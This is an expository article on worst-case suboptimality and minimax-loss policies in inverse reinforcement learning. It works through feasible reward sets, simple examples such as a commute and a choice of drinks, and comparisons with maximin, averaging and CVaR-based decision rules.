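# Worst-Case Suboptimality: How Far a Policy Can Fall Short When Only an Expert's Behaviour Is Known

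## What an expert's behaviour reveals about preferences

Worst-case suboptimality is a measure in decision theory and machine learning for judging a plan when nobody has written down the goal. An observer watches someone competent, called the expert, and wants to act well by the expert's standards. Usually many different preferences would explain the expert's behaviour. Worst-case suboptimality is the most the plan could fall short of the best available plan under any of those preferences. Computing it first requires knowing which preferences fit the behaviour.

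Economists have tried to infer preferences from behaviour for decades, and machine-learning researchers have done so since about 2000. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health economists who watch physicians choose treatments to learn how they weigh risk against benefit. Engineers have a more practical motive, since people can often do a task much better than they can describe it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the exact weights that a good driver puts on factors such as following distance, speed and lane changes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and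 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is from Google Maps. Researchers there inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### A commute as a decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what the person can do in each state) and the probability that each action taken in a given state leads to each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and the person tries to maximise the expected total reward.

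A commuter can leave home by the motorway or by the town road. The motorway is clear on 80% of mornings and jammed on the other 20%. The town road leads to a fork, where one branch follows the high street and the other follows the river. The commuter takes the motorway every day. The commuter's reward function might be, for example, minus the number of minutes on the road or minus the number of traffic lights.

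| State and action | Visits per morning | Reward: minutes | Reward: traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, take the motorway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At home, take the town road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the clear motorway, drive on | 0.8 | −20 | −2 |
| On the jammed motorway, drive on | 0.2 | −40 | −2 |
| At the fork, take the high street | 0 | −30 | −9 |
| At the fork, take the river road | 0 | −35 | −6 |

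The column of visits is the occupancy measure of the commuter's policy, which gives the expected number of times the policy visits each state and takes each action there. When a process has no fixed end, researchers usually discount future visits, counting a visit *t* steps ahead as γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the result by 1 − γ, which turns the occupancies into proportions that sum to one.

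Occupancies are useful because they separate what a person does from what the person wants. Write d(s, a) for the occupancy of action *a* in state *s* under a policy π, and r(s, a) for the reward. The policy's expected total reward is then

J(π; r) = Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For the commuter who counts minutes this gives 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−40) = −24. The high street would give −30 and the river road −35. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation as two steps: the first goes from the policy to its occupancy measure and does not involve the reward at all, and the second is linear.

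A policy's expected reward is linear in both the reward function and the occupancy measure. If every reward doubles, so does the value of every policy. If the commuter tosses a coin each morning between the motorway and the high street, the occupancy measure lies halfway between those of the two routes, and so does the expected reward, at −27. The occupancy measures of the three routes are three points, and those of their random mixtures fill the triangle between them. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and an optimal policy is a point of the triangle that lies furthest in that direction. At least one corner is always optimal, although a whole edge can tie.

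### Why the reward function has no unique answer

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the formal problem and identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

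For example, the motorway is the commuter's best route under both the reward that counts minutes and the reward that counts traffic lights. The traffic-light reward gives it −2, against −6 for the river road and −9 for the high street. Recording a thousand more mornings on the motorway would not help an observer tell which of the two rewards the commuter has.

A reward of zero for every state and action would also explain the commuter's behaviour, because it gives every policy the same value and so makes every policy optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this trivial reward among the explanations that make the problem ill-posed. A stronger assumption about the expert can rule it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider an expert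 who takes every optimal action with some positive probability. With an all-zero reward, such a commuter would eventually take the town road. But many people who are indifferent between two routes stick to one of them, so the assumption is not safe for human behaviour.

Rescaling is another source of ambiguity. Counting seconds instead of minutes multiplies every reward by 60 and changes no choice. Adding the same constant to every step can also leave choices unchanged, but only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise under control, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice. Each of the commuter's trips has two steps, so a bonus of 5 per step raises every trip's total by 10. If the river road had an extra junction, its total would rise by 15, and the bonus would favour that route.

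Rewards can also move between steps without affecting behaviour. Suppose the commuter gains 10 points on reaching the fork and loses 10 on leaving it, so the total for every route stays the same. The general version, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the run starts (and on where it ends, if Φ is not zero there).

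An expert's behaviour reveals least about the states the expert never visits. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much an optimal expert's behaviour determines about the reward, and found that the reward in unvisited states can take almost any value, provided no detour into those states becomes worthwhile. For instance, the river road could have a reward of +100 if turning onto the town road had a reward of −200. An observer of this commuter therefore learns that neither branch of the town road is better than the motorway, but not which branch the commuter would prefer.

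Much of this ambiguity is harmless while circumstances stay the same. With the motorway open, a planner who counted minutes and one who counted traffic lights would both choose the motorway. If the motorway closes, the first planner takes the high street and the second takes the river road, and at least one of them is wrong about the commuter's preferences. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity causes harm only when the candidate rewards lead to different outcomes in the application at hand.

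### The feasible set

Researchers long dealt with the ambiguity by picking one reward function. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and later authors proposed other criteria, such as maximum entropy (roughly, the explanation that assumes least beyond the data). More recently, theorists have kept all the candidates. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study how much data it takes to estimate the full set of candidates, which they call the feasible reward set, and leave the choice among them for later.

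For an optimal expert with policy πₑ, the definition that suits the worst-case measure comes from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*:

feasible set = { r : J(πₑ; r) = max J(π; r) },

where the maximum runs over all policies π. A reward function belongs to the set if the expert's value under it equals the best attainable value. The same definition works for utilities of any other kind, with the utility's score for each policy in place of J.

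For the commuter, let the two rewards at home be zero, and write *c* and *j* for the rewards on the clear and the jammed motorway, *h* for the high street and *v* for the river road. The feasible set then consists of every reward function with 0.8c + 0.2j ≥ h and 0.8c + 0.2j ≥ v. In the picture of the triangle, these reward functions are the directions in which no point lies further out than the motorway's corner. Kim and colleagues describe the general case, in which the feasible rewards form the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure.

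Metelli and colleagues had used a stricter definition, under which the expert's policy must be optimal from every state, including those the expert never visits. To apply it to the commuter, an observer would have to know what the commuter would do at the fork. If the commuter would take the high street, the condition h ≥ v would be added to the other two, and the traffic-light reward would be ruled out. Lazzati and colleagues object that the extra requirement is unnecessary if the goal is only to get the best value from the actual starting point, and that a record of the expert's trips cannot show what the expert would do in unvisited states. The wider definition is better suited to a worst-case analysis because it does not exclude a preference based on behaviour that nobody observed.

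Rescaling a reward changes no choices, so either version of the set is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that a worst case over such a set would be infinite, so the size of rewards must be limited first. Metelli and colleagues keep every reward between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues require non-negative rewards that sum to one, which excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same everywhere.

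### Other kinds of evidence

Some experts are suboptimal, and information can also come from sources other than demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a condition the true reward function must meet. The table gives the main cases. Q(s, a; r) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, and G(A; r) is the total reward along a trajectory A (one run through states and actions).

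| Evidence | Reward functions that remain | For the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | J(πₑ; r) = max J(π; r) | The motorway is worth at least as much as either town route |
| Nearly optimal expert, with slack *t* | J(πₑ; r) ≥ max J(π; r) − t | The motorway falls short of the better town route by *t* at most |
| Expert who chooses at random, better actions more often | The probability of *a* in *s* is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a; r)) | Motorway on nine days in ten: it is worth exactly 2.2 more than the better town route, if β = 1 |
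| Firm comparison: trajectory B is at least as good as A | G(A; r) ≤ G(B; r) | A trip by the river is at least as good as one by the high street |
| Noisy comparison: the judge picks A with probability *q* | q = exp G(A; r) / (exp G(A; r) + exp G(B; r)) | High street picked one time in four: the river trip is worth exactly 1.1 more |

Slack widens the set, and how much of it to allow is a practical problem of its own. The random expert needs more explanation. The number β governs how closely the choices follow the values: near zero the expert chooses almost blindly, and at high values the expert almost always takes the best action. Economists usually attribute the randomness to things that the observer cannot see, such as a colleague to pick up on the way, while machine-learning researchers often describe an expert who gains something from keeping choices varied. Kang proves that, under standard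 assumptions about the hidden factors, both stories produce the same choice probabilities, so behaviour cannot tell them apart. (In that shared model, Q also takes account of the randomness in the expert's later choices, which the simpler rule in the table ignores.)

A noisy expert can reveal more than a perfect one. The perfect commuter's choice shows only that the motorway is at least as good as the alternative. The noisy commuter's choices also show how much better it is, because the frequency of the lesser choice depends on how much worse that choice is. Skalse and colleagues find the same for comparisons between trajectories, where noisy answers reveal the size of the difference and noiseless ones reveal only the order. The extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, on having enough data to know the frequencies, and on knowing β. An observer who does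 not know β can double all the rewards, halve β and predict the same choices, so the scale of the rewards is again ambiguous.

Several pieces of evidence combine by intersection, so a reward function remains a candidate only if it meets every condition. Suppose the commuter, who always takes the motorway, also says that a trip by the river is at least as good as one by the high street. This rules out the reward that counts minutes, which gives the river trip −35 and the high street trip −30, but keeps the one that counts traffic lights. It also keeps the all-zero reward, under which the two trips tie. A noisy comparison in which the commuter picked the river three times in four would rule out the all-zero reward too.

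The combined set is never larger than any of the sets that go into it, so more evidence can narrow the possibilities but never widen them. However, the combined set is only guaranteed to contain the expert's real preferences if the assumptions behind it are correct. If an observer treats a careless driver as optimal, the set may exclude the driver's real preferences or even be empty, which would show that some assumption was false.

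### Utility, reward function and risk utility

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli use the word "utility" for a policy's expected total reward, whereas *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) uses it for a person's attitude to risk. From here on, a utility is any function that scores policies according to someone's preferences. A reward function is a utility that gives each state and action a number and adds the numbers up over time. A risk utility is a function applied to the total reward of a run before taking the expectation.

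The commuter's jams show why the last of these needs its own name. Suppose only minutes matter, but every minute beyond 35 counts tenfold because the commuter would be late for work. A clear run still counts as 20, but a jam now counts as 35 + 50 = 85, so the motorway's average rises from 24 to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 85 = 33. The high street, at a reliable 30, becomes the better route. The reward function has not changed, only the commuter's attitude to risk. Risk utilities also have feasible sets. If an observer knows that the reward counts minutes, seeing this commuter take the motorway every day rules out the tenfold penalty.

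"Regret", "suboptimality" and the plainer "loss" all mean the value of the best available policy under a given utility minus the value of the chosen policy.

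## The largest possible loss, defined and worked through

A policy's loss under one utility is found by subtraction, but an observer who has a feasible set of utilities does not know which one to use. The policy's worst-case suboptimality is its largest loss under any utility in the set.

### The definition in three steps

The definition involves two tasks. The expert acts in one of them, and this behaviour determines the feasible set F. The observer will act in the other, the target task, which may have different options, constraints or transition probabilities. Write u(π) for the score that a utility *u* gives to a policy π in the target task. Then:

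1. The loss of π under *u* is L(π; u) = max u(π′) − u(π), where the maximum runs over all policies π′ available in the target task.
2. The worst-case suboptimality of π is W(π) = max L(π; u), where the maximum runs over all utilities *u* in F.
3. The guaranteed loss is W* = min W(π), where the minimum runs over all policies π available in the target task. A policy that reaches this minimum is a minimax-loss policy.

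Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, set out the same three steps for reward functions. They were studying software that asks a user about rewards before planning for them. They trace the criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it, and describe it as a game in which one player picks a policy and an adversary then picks the feasible reward that makes that policy's loss largest. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definitions to learn from demonstrations, and train a second policy to stand in for the best alternative.

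The first step compares the chosen policy only with policies that are possible in the target task. Lazzati and Metelli define the measure for a new environment with a cost limit, and they apply that limit to both the chosen policy and the policy they compare it with. An option that is no longer available therefore never adds to the loss.

### A drink when the tea has run out

Suppose an expert who is offered tea, coffee and juice takes tea. The drinks are worth *t*, *c* and *j* to the expert, each between 0 and 1. The feasible set contains every combination of these values with *t* ≥ *c* and *t* ≥ *j*. The next day there is no tea, and the observer has to serve coffee or juice.

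The expert's choice of tea doesn't show whether coffee or juice is better. If tea is worth 1, coffee and juice can each be worth anything from 0 to 1. Serving coffee can therefore lose 1, if coffee is worth 0 and juice is worth 1. Serving juice can also lose 1, if the values are reversed.

The observer can do better by tossing a coin. Whichever drink is better, the coin toss loses half the difference in value on average. The difference is at most 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.5. Any other mix serves one of the drinks more than half the time, and loses more than 0.5 if that drink is worth 0 and the other is worth 1.

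The figure of 0.5 is an average over coin tosses. If coffee is worth 0 and juice 1, the expert loses nothing when the coin comes up juice and loses 1 when it comes up coffee. The calculation also takes the expert's preferences as fixed before the toss, so the worst case is the worst utility for the mix as a whole. (Whether it is reasonable to randomise at all is a separate question.)

Now suppose the observer learns that juice is at most 0.4 better than coffee. Serving coffee can then lose at most 0.4, while serving juice can still lose 1. If the observer serves coffee with probability *p*, the expected loss is at most 0.4*p* when juice is better and at most 1 − *p* when coffee is better. Raising *p* increases the first limit and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving 0.4*p* = 1 − *p* gives *p* = 5/7 and a largest expected loss of 2/7, or about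 0.29.

| What the observer serves | Largest loss at first | Largest loss if juice is at most 0.4 better |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0.4 |
| Juice | 1 | 1 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coffee with probability 5/7, otherwise juice | 5/7 | 2/7 |

Each drink on its own could still be worth anything from 0 to 1 after the new evidence. The evidence helps because it limits the difference between the drinks' values. An observer who recorded only a separate range for each drink would miss that limit.

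### The formula for two options

The same reasoning works for any two options, A and B. Let *a* be the most that A can lose, which is the largest value of u(B) − u(A) over the feasible set, and let *b* be the most that B can lose. Suppose both are positive. A policy that chooses A with probability *p* then has a worst-case suboptimality equal to the larger of pa and (1 − p)b. Setting the two equal gives

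p = b/(a + b) and W* = ab/(a + b).

The option that can lose less gets the higher probability. The mix's worst case is always smaller than that of either option alone, but at least half that of the safer option. Mixing helps most when *a* and *b* are equal, as they were at first with coffee and juice, and hardly at all when one is much larger than the other.

If *a* is zero or negative, A is never worse than B, so the observer can choose A with no loss. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) contains the same result for a choice between two treatments, and derives the mix by balancing the two worst-case losses. When randomising is not possible, the best choice is the option with the smaller maximum loss, according to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025). Here, that would mean serving coffee and accepting a possible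 loss of 0.4.

A mix can also split a population between the options instead of choosing one by lottery. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a health planner who can divide patients between two treatments but knows only a range for each treatment's average outcome. Suppose treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Then *a* is 90 − 40 = 50 percentage points and *b* is 60 − 30 = 30. The planner gives A to three patients in eight and B to the rest, which keeps the cure rate within about 19 points of the best attainable.

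The formula also corrects a published example with two feasible rewards. Under one, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0; under the other, A is worth 1 − Δ and B is worth 1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that when Δ is small, an equal mix of the two actions is better than always taking A. But if Δ is 0.1, the equal mix can lose up to 0.5, while always taking A can lose at most 0.1. The minimax-loss policy takes A with probability 10/11 and can lose at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

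### What the guaranteed loss promises

If the observer adopts a minimax-loss policy and the expert's real utility is in the feasible set, the expert's expected utility is at most W* below what the best policy available in the target task would give. No other policy has a smaller bound given the same evidence. The actual loss can be anywhere from zero to W*. For example, if the expert likes coffee and juice equally, every mix of the two has zero loss.

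The bound fails if the real utility is missing from the set. Manski notes that decision theory takes the list of possibilities as given and does not deal with any that nobody thought to list. If juice were really 0.9 better than coffee, the mix with 5/7 coffee would lose about 0.64, more than twice the supposed maximum.

The loss can also be small when the result is bad. If the juice runs out too, coffee is the only option and the guaranteed loss is zero, even if the expert cannot stand coffee. The guaranteed loss can therefore rise or fall as options disappear. It was zero when tea was available, 0.5 with coffee and juice, and zero again with coffee alone.

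Sometimes even the smallest worst case is too large to accept. Lazzati and Metelli call W* the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. No mix of coffee and juice guarantees an expected loss below 0.1, so an observer who needs that guarantee must collect more evidence or accept a weaker kind.

Finally, more than one policy may have the smallest worst-case loss. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several decision rules can tie in this way, and that two of them can recommend different actions from the same data. An observer then needs another reason to choose between them.

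### Copying the expert in the expert's own task

The possible loss can be zero even when the feasible set is large. If the tea had not run out, for example, the observer could have served tea and lost nothing under any feasible utility.

This holds in general. Suppose that the target task is the expert's own task, that the expert is exactly optimal, and that the observer knows the expert's policy πₑ. The proof takes three lines:

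- By the definition of the feasible set, u(πₑ) = max u(π) for every *u* in F.
- The loss L(πₑ; u) is therefore zero for every *u* in F, and so W(πₑ) = 0.
- No loss can be negative, so W* = 0 as well.

The proof does not depend on the size of the feasible set. The set may contain utilities that differ in almost every way, as long as they all make the expert's policy optimal.

Full observation only requires the observer to know what the expert does in the states the expert visits, because a copy that starts in the same place never leaves those states. For example, an observer can copy the commuter's trips on the motorway without knowing which branch of the town road the commuter would take.

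Policies other than copying the expert can also have zero loss. If an exactly optimal expert chooses tea on some days and coffee on others, and the expert's tastes do not change, then the two drinks must be equally good. Serving tea every day would therefore also have zero loss.

Worst-case suboptimality matters when at least one of these conditions fails, most obviously when the task changes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the standard models of how an expert's behaviour depends on the reward. None of them guarantees that an inferred reward will have the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that demonstrations in a fixed environment leave an ambiguity about the reward that is specific to that environment.

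A new starting point can matter too, because the wider feasible set used here does not determine which branch the commuter would prefer on a day that began at the fork. This difficulty does not arise in the 2022 paper, whose models describe the expert's behaviour in every state.

The expert may also make mistakes. If the observer allows a slack of 0.1, the feasible set includes utilities under which coffee is 0.1 better than the tea the expert took, so copying the expert can lose up to 0.1. In general, copying the expert in the same task loses at most the slack, provided the slack is at least as large as the expert's actual shortfall.

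Incomplete data have a similar effect. Suppose the expert has one drink in the morning and another in the evening, and the observer has seen only the mornings. The expert's tastes may differ between the two, so serving tea in the evening can lose 1. The observer minimises the largest possible loss by serving each of the three drinks with equal probability, which can still lose 2/3.

### Basic properties

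The worst-case suboptimality of a policy is zero only if the policy is optimal under every feasible utility, since a loss under even one would make the maximum positive. The guaranteed loss is therefore zero exactly when a single policy is optimal under the whole set. Kim and colleagues use this property to judge how well imperfect demonstrators reveal an optimal expert's preferences. They compute the largest loss of the optimal expert's policy over the rewards that remain. If it is zero, that policy is optimal under all of them.

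The guaranteed loss can reach zero while much about the expert's preferences remains uncertain. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and five actions. They started with a range for every reward and narrowed the ranges through yes-or-no questions, concentrating on rewards that mattered to the minimax-loss policy or to the policy that could outperform it by the most. On average, fewer than 100 questions reduced the guaranteed loss to zero. At that point the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width.

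Shrinking the feasible set never increases the worst-case suboptimality of any policy, because a maximum over fewer utilities cannot be larger. The guaranteed loss cannot rise either, but it may stay the same. For example, an observer who learns that tea is worth at least 0.9 can discard many utilities, but the guaranteed loss with coffee and juice remains 0.5 because those two drinks can still be worth anything from 0 to 1.

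For reward functions, worst-case suboptimality is convex in the occupancy measure. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its worst case is no larger than the average of theirs, and it can be much smaller. For example, coffee and juice can each lose 1, but the mix halfway between them can lose only 0.5. Convexity holds because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so the loss under any one reward is a constant minus a linear function, and the maximum of such functions is convex. It also means that if no small change to a policy can lower its worst case, no other policy has a lower one.

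Zhou and Li state that the problem is convex in the policy itself. In a task with several steps, whether this is true depends on how the observer averages two policies. It is true if the observer picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout, but it can fail if the observer averages the action probabilities separately in each state, because expected reward is not generally linear in those probabilities.

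Adding a constant to a utility doesn't change any loss. If every drink is worth 5 more to the expert, both terms in the subtraction rise by 5, so their difference stays the same. The constant can differ between feasible utilities, but for each utility it must be the same for every policy.

### Why utilities need a limit

Multiplying a utility by a positive constant doesn't change the expert's choices, but it multiplies every loss by the same constant. For example, a policy that loses 0.1 under *u* loses 100 under 1,000*u*. So without a limit on the size of utilities, a policy that loses anything under some feasible utility has an infinite worst-case loss.

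Copying an optimal expert in the same task still has a worst case of zero, because a loss of zero stays zero when multiplied. But when no policy is optimal under every feasible utility, every policy has an infinite worst case, so the measure does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. For example, coffee, juice and every mix of the two would all have the same worst case.

Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a small example with three actions, in which the expert takes the first. The actions have different effects in the target task. If the observer always takes the first action there, one feasible reward gives zero for that action and *k* in the states that another action reaches. If the observer does anything else, another feasible reward gives *k* for the first action. The loss is proportional to *k* in both cases, and *k* can be arbitrarily large.

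The same problem arises in statistics. Manski considers a treatment that only some people in a population received, and asks what the average outcome would be if everyone received it. With no limit on outcomes and no further assumptions, that average could be any number, because we don't know how the untreated would have responded. If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1 and 70% of people received the treatment, the data narrow the average to a range of width 0.3.

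Only the differences between policies' values need a limit. The values themselves can be huge, because a constant added to all of them cancels when one is subtracted from another. In practice, researchers usually limit the reward function directly. A figure for worst-case suboptimality is therefore meaningful only relative to the chosen limits. In the coffee and juice example, the loss of 0.5 is half the largest difference the assumptions allow.

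The choice of limits can also change which policy is best. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it is unclear what bias comes from limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 rather than to some other bounded set. The commuter example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the motorway closes and the only candidate rewards are minus the minutes and minus the traffic lights. The high street can lose 3 (traffic lights) and the river road can lose 5 (minutes), so the minimax-loss policy takes the high street with probability 5/8. Counting time in seconds leaves the commuter's possible preferences unchanged, but the river road can then lose 300, and the probability of taking the high street rises to 99%.

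## Cautious, committed and averaged choices compared

Minimising the largest loss is one of several ways to choose a policy given a set of feasible utilities. An observer can instead trust a single utility from the set, guard against low returns, compare the policy with the expert, or average over the whole set. Depending on the rule, the same evidence can lead to opposite choices.

### Five rules and two routes

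Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, give a small example that distinguishes the rules. The expert's route is worth 100 under one utility, u₁, and 70 under another, u₂. The only other route is worth 90 under both. The expert's route is therefore 20 short of the best under u₂, but the example allows a slack of 25, so both utilities are in the feasible set F.

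| Rule | What the observer does | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to one utility | Pick any *u* in F and maximise u(π) | Expert's route if the pick is u₁, alternative if it is u₂ |
| Maximin | Maximise the worst-case return, min u(π) | Alternative |
| Minimax loss | Minimise the worst-case suboptimality, max [max u(π′) − u(π)] | Expert's route with probability 1/3 |
| Smallest imitation gap | Minimise max [u(πₑ) − u(π)] | Expert's route |
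| Average | Maximise Σ w(u) × u(π), where the weights w(u) sum to one | Expert's route if w(u₁) is above 2/3, alternative if it is below |

To check these answers, let *p* be the probability of taking the expert's route. The observer then expects 90 + 10p under u₁ and 90 − 20p under u₂.

Committing to one utility means taking the route that utility favours. The evidence doesn't show which utility to pick, so the choice of route is arbitrary too.

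Under maximin, the observer always takes the alternative, because any use of the expert's route lowers the return under u₂ below 90. Minimising the worst-case imitation gap leads the observer to copy the expert instead. The alternative is better than the expert's route under u₂, so the gap there is negative and only u₁ matters. Under u₁ the gap is 10(1 − p), which falls to zero when the observer always takes the expert's route.

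The minimax-loss rule uses the formula for two options. The expert's route can lose 20 and the alternative can lose 10, so the rule takes the expert's route with probability p = 10/(20 + 10) = 1/3, and the largest expected loss is 20/3, or about 6.7. An observer who cannot randomise would take the alternative.

With a weight of *q* on u₁, the average value is 90 + p(30q − 20). The term in brackets is positive when *q* is above 2/3 and negative when it is below, so the observer takes one route or the other. Mixing does equally well only when *q* is exactly 2/3, because every mix then has the same average value.

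| Policy | Value under u₁ | Value under u₂ | Worst return | Worst loss | Worst imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternative | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert's route with probability 1/3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Each policy in the table is best on one of the three worst-case measures. An observer who needs a return of at least 85 should choose the alternative. The mix doesn't guarantee that much, but its return is never more than 6.7 below the best possible return.

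The rules disagree here because the expert is only nearly optimal. If the expert were exactly optimal, no policy would do better in the expert's own task under any feasible utility, so copying the expert would be a best choice under the other four rules too.

Maximin also depends on something that choices between routes cannot reveal. Suppose both routes are worth 30 more under u₂, so that the expert's route is worth 100 and the alternative 120. The losses stay the same, but the worst-case return is now 100 for the expert's route and 90 for the alternative. Maximin therefore switches to the expert's route. The other four rules' choices do not change.

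Maximin, however, is easier to apply one step at a time. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) adopts it for medical treatment plans that adapt to a patient's history. The paper's method works backwards from the last decision, which a planner cannot do with losses because each plan's loss depends on the value of every other plan. The paper also rejects a prior, because a prior would bring back the unsupported assumptions that the set of possibilities was meant to avoid. According to the review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists who study policy choice have mostly minimised the largest expected loss instead, although the review concedes that a loss has no obvious concrete meaning.

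### An early test of maximin

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain. The weights are unknown but lie between −1 and 1. Several experts can contribute evidence, each with their own slack and environment, as long as the environments have the same features.

Their practical algorithm treats maximin as a repeated game between a planner and an adversary. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of the adversary's earlier weights, and the adversary finds the feasible weights that are worst for the planner's earlier policies. Before choosing, both add random noise to their totals from earlier rounds. After *T* rounds, the planner picks one of its *T* policies at random and follows it. With high probability, the worst-case return of this mix is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible,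 so halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds.

In the first experiment, the expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had one of four terrain types. The planner then had to cross a larger grid where a fifth type made up 20% of the cells. Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. A baseline that assigned a random reward to the fifth terrain often went through it. When every move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maximin policy kept further away from the unknown terrain and entered it only occasionally.

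The result follows almost directly from the rule. The expert never encountered the fifth terrain, so its weight could be as low as −1, and a planner who assumes the worst will go around it unless the detour loses too much reward. Huang and colleagues report how much of each path crossed each terrain, but not how much reward the detours lost. That reward would have been wasted if the fifth terrain had been harmless.

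The second experiment is more informative because extra evidence made the planner less cautious. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, on a track with two zones whose rewards were hidden from the planner. One expert had practised with only the left zone, where each step lost 2 points, and stayed to the right. A planner that learned from this expert alone avoided both zones and kept to a narrow strip near the centre. A second expert had practised with only the right zone, where each step gained 2 points, and spent time there. When the planner learned from both experts, it used more of the track and moved further to the right. These are toy problems from 2018, and the pole-balancing software could find only approximately optimal policies, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it would work at scale.

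### Trading the average against the worst outcomes

Maximin gives full weight to the worst feasible reward, however unlikely, whereas averaging can permit a disaster if it is unlikely enough. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the right amount of caution depends on the application. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern faces much less risk.

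Their method needs a probability distribution over reward functions. The distribution can be a prior or the result of updating a prior on demonstrations. Each policy then has a range of possible values, one for each reward function. The method measures the bad end of this range by the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst outcomes. At a level α of 0.95, for example, CVaR is the average value over the worst 5% of the probability. The planner chooses the policy that maximises

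λ × E[ψ(π, r)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, r)].

Here E is the average over reward functions, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets, and ψ measures how well the policy does under the reward *r*. Brown and colleagues test two versions of ψ. The first is the policy's expected reward, J(π; r). The second, which they call baseline regret, is J(π; r) − J(πₑ; r), the amount by which the policy beats the expert.

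At λ = 1 both versions reduce to averaging, because the expert's average value is the same whatever the planner does. At λ = 0 only the worst outcomes count. If α is high enough that every candidate reward has probability at least 1 − α, CVaR is the single worst outcome. The first version then becomes maximin, and the second minimises the worst imitation gap.

In the two-route example, suppose u₁ has probability 0.8, u₂ has probability 0.2, and α is 0.9. The worst 10% of outcomes for the expert's route all fall under u₂, so its CVaR is 70, while its average is 94. The alternative's CVaR and average are both 90. In the first version, the expert's route scores 94λ + 70(1 − λ), which is more than the alternative's 90 when λ is above 5/6. In the baseline version, the alternative is worse than the expert's route by 4 on average and by 10 in the worst 10%, so the planner copies the expert at every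 value of λ.

The planner can compute the best policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program uses occupancy measures and a sample of reward functions. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. A related measure, the value at risk, marks the boundary of the worst 5% of outcomes but does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. It is also much harder to optimise (NP-hard).

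Their first experiment had no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four stages, and at each stage the owner can replace its parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a lot, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The averaging policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies between these two had slightly lower expected returns than the averaging policy but did much better in the worst 1% of outcomes.

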